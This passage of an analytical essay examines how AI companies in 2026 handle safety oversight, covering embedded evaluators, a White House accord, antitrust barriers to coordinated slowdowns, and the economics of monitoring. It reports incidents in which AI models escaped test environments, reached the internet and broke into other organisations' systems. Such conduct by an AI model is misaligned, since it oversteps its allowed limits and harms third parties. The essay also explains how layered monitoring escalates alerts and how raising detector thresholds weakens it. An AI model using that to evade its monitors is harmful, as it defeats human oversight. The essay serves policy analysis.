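In October, Anthropic gave this access to six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information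 and ask for publication to be delayed.

TD Bank's regulator heard for three years that new monitoring was coming, and an examiner with an employee's access might have noticed that nobody had switched it on. Evaluators with similar access to AI companies could also measure parts of the oversight gap that the companies won't publish, such as the share of AI-written code that people review. They would cost very little, since even at $500,000 each, six evaluators would come to $3 million a year.

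METR can only report what it finds, whereas a nuclear regulator can keep a reactor closed until its owner fixes the faults. Six people also can't check everything, just as the NRC's resident inspectors couldn't at Millstone. The companies let the evaluators in voluntarily and could presumably end or narrow the arrangement.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection that companies should set up:

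1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including whether it could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and that keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks the controls.
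4. An independent committee of the board that hears from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The board committee is a sensible addition because managers can ignore auditors, as managers at TD Bank did for years. Ignoring auditors is harder when a committee must ensure that problems are fixed, provided its members are willing to overrule the chief executive.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord carries no penalties and lets companies decide how fast to develop new models, so it doesn't slow the race in Gan's model. The four layers also don't specify how much a company must spend on them. A company could satisfy the accord with a large or small monitoring team, as long as its auditors judged that the controls worked.

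Common standards could limit this freedom, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to write them. But rivals that meet to agree on how carefully to develop a product risk breaking competition law.

### The law against agreeing to slow down

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A company can slow its own research, as Anthropic did in November, and companies can usually agree on technical safety standards. Agreeing to limit how fast they all improve their products is much riskier legally, because it resembles a deal between manufacturers to hold back better goods.

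Such an agreement may be unlawful even if its motive is good. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead engineers to do cheap and dangerous work. This argument resembles the worry that competition makes firms cut oversight. The Supreme Court rejected the defence and said that such an argument should be made to Congress.

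Amodei acknowledged in his September essay that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. He asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said safety work needn't wait for a waiver. Altman had told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

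On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. To win, the subscribers will have to show that the companies made an agreement, and similar opinions from several chief executives about a danger that worries them all may not be enough. But the suit could make executives more careful about what they say to each other.

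That caution matters most when each company would slow down if it expected the others to, as at intermediate levels of danger in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Companies that can't discuss a common pace will find it harder to form that expectation. Public reports from embedded evaluators might help, since a company could read that its rival had slowed down and then independently decide to do the same.

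Congress could avoid the antitrust problem by setting a limit itself, because a company that obeys a law hasn't conspired with anyone. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a business group's question opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026).

### Why the companies held back

Incidents best explain OpenAI's behaviour. Its August pause followed the Hugging Face attack, and its September pause followed another failure to keep a model off the internet. An accident gives a company new evidence about the probability and cost of the next one. That evidence raises the expected loss in the break-even condition, so more checking is worth paying for.

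Incidents also influenced Anthropic, although none directly prompted its delay. Amodei wrote that every leading company should act as though the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. In four cases, Claude models had themselves reached the internet from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Amodei's other main reason for slowing down was that AI had begun to speed up AI research.

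Fear of government action probably contributed to Anthropic's delay. In June 2026, the US government effectively took the company's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models off the market by placing export controls on them, then worked with Anthropic to improve their security before it could offer them again (Fortune, 2026). A company that has lost sales this way has good reason to secure its next model in advance. The Trump administration opposed new safety rules, but Anthropic announced the delay after elections that made tougher legislation more likely.

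OpenAI and Anthropic have also asked for regulation. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) calls for mandatory national safety requirements on OpenAI's behalf and endorses California bills, some of which the company hadn't supported before. A company that expects to slow down gains from a law that also slows its rivals, so these appeals are consistent with both self-interest and sincere concern.

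Anthropic was also well placed to wait. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei first called for a slowdown, Anthropic was leading the race, had just made a profit two quarters in a row and was preparing to go public. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader likewise uses its lead to improve safety. But money alone doesn't produce restraint, since Meta cut its moderators while making about $60 billion a year.

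Siddiqui reports that demand for OpenAI's Astra model had left the company so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A pause in training may therefore have cost OpenAI less than it appears, if it could use the idle chips to serve customers. The company says only that its new security standards caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

It is hardest to test whether companies act from conviction, because the same actions also serve their interests. Amodei says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He also says competition can improve safety. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its responsible practices persuaded them to join, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

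If this works as Amodei says, careless companies lose researchers, which raises their liability share. The pressure to be careful would be strongest while good researchers are scarce, and it would weaken if AI systems took over most of their work.

The companies' earlier behaviour is hard to explain by competition alone. OpenAI shortened its tests in 2024 and 2025 and paused its training in 2026, though it had strong rivals throughout. The evidence of danger and the government's readiness to intervene did change over that time. Restraint that depends on them could last through a bad year for profits, but it might fade after a long period without incidents.

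Anthropic now also has investors to satisfy. It announced the training delay less than two weeks after its stock market debut (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Caskey and Ozel's study found that injuries were more common at listed firms that only just met analysts' forecasts. A delay that made Anthropic miss a forecast, or lose its lead to OpenAI, would test its convictions much better than a delay made while it was ahead.

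### Testing a model and monitoring it in use

Testing and monitoring come under different kinds of pressure. A company tests a model mostly before release, so testing costs about the same whether a thousand people use the model or a billion. In a race, the delay from testing usually costs a company far more than the testers do, as in the earlier example of three tied labs. The company therefore has a strong reason to shorten its tests even when its margins are wide.

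Anthropic has also agreed to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. If it finished such a model every four months, its researchers would be unable to use its best model for this work about 12% of the time. The delay wouldn't affect customers, so it would harm only Anthropic's competitive position.

Monitoring barely delays a release, but its cost grows with use. OpenAI's system starts with simple detectors that inspect the model's internal activity for each word or word fragment it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. At East Palestine,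 by contrast, Norfolk Southern's rules let a train continue after a warning unless an analyst decided to act.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) likens the 20% monitoring cost to giving up a fifth of a computing cluster. The true share of the company's computing power is smaller. OpenAI adds 20 units of monitoring to every 100 units of monitored activity, so monitoring takes up a sixth of the combined total. If the monitored activity accounts for 30% of everything the company runs, monitoring adds only 6% to its computing bill.

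OpenAI's estimate covers training and evaluation inside the company, but a similar system for customers could determine whether a service is profitable. Suppose a task uses $1 of computing power and sells for $1.50. Monitoring that adds 20% to the computing cost lowers the profit from 50 cents to 30. If rivals drive the price down to $1.15, the company earns 15 cents per task without monitoring and loses 5 cents with it. According to eWeek, OpenAI has said it won't pass its monitoring costs directly to customers, so they would first reduce its own margin.

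Thin margins therefore threaten monitoring more than testing, and a company can reduce monitoring without dismissing anyone. Suppose simple detectors add 2% to the cost of a task and pass on 6% of activity to investigators that use three times as much computing power as the activity itself. Monitoring then adds 2% + 6% × 3 = 20% to the cost of the task. Raising the threshold so that the detectors pass on only 3% cuts this to 11%. TD Bank saved money similarly when it left its monitoring scenarios switched off. A higher threshold might be justified if most of the dropped alerts were false alarms, but only someone with access to the alerts could check.
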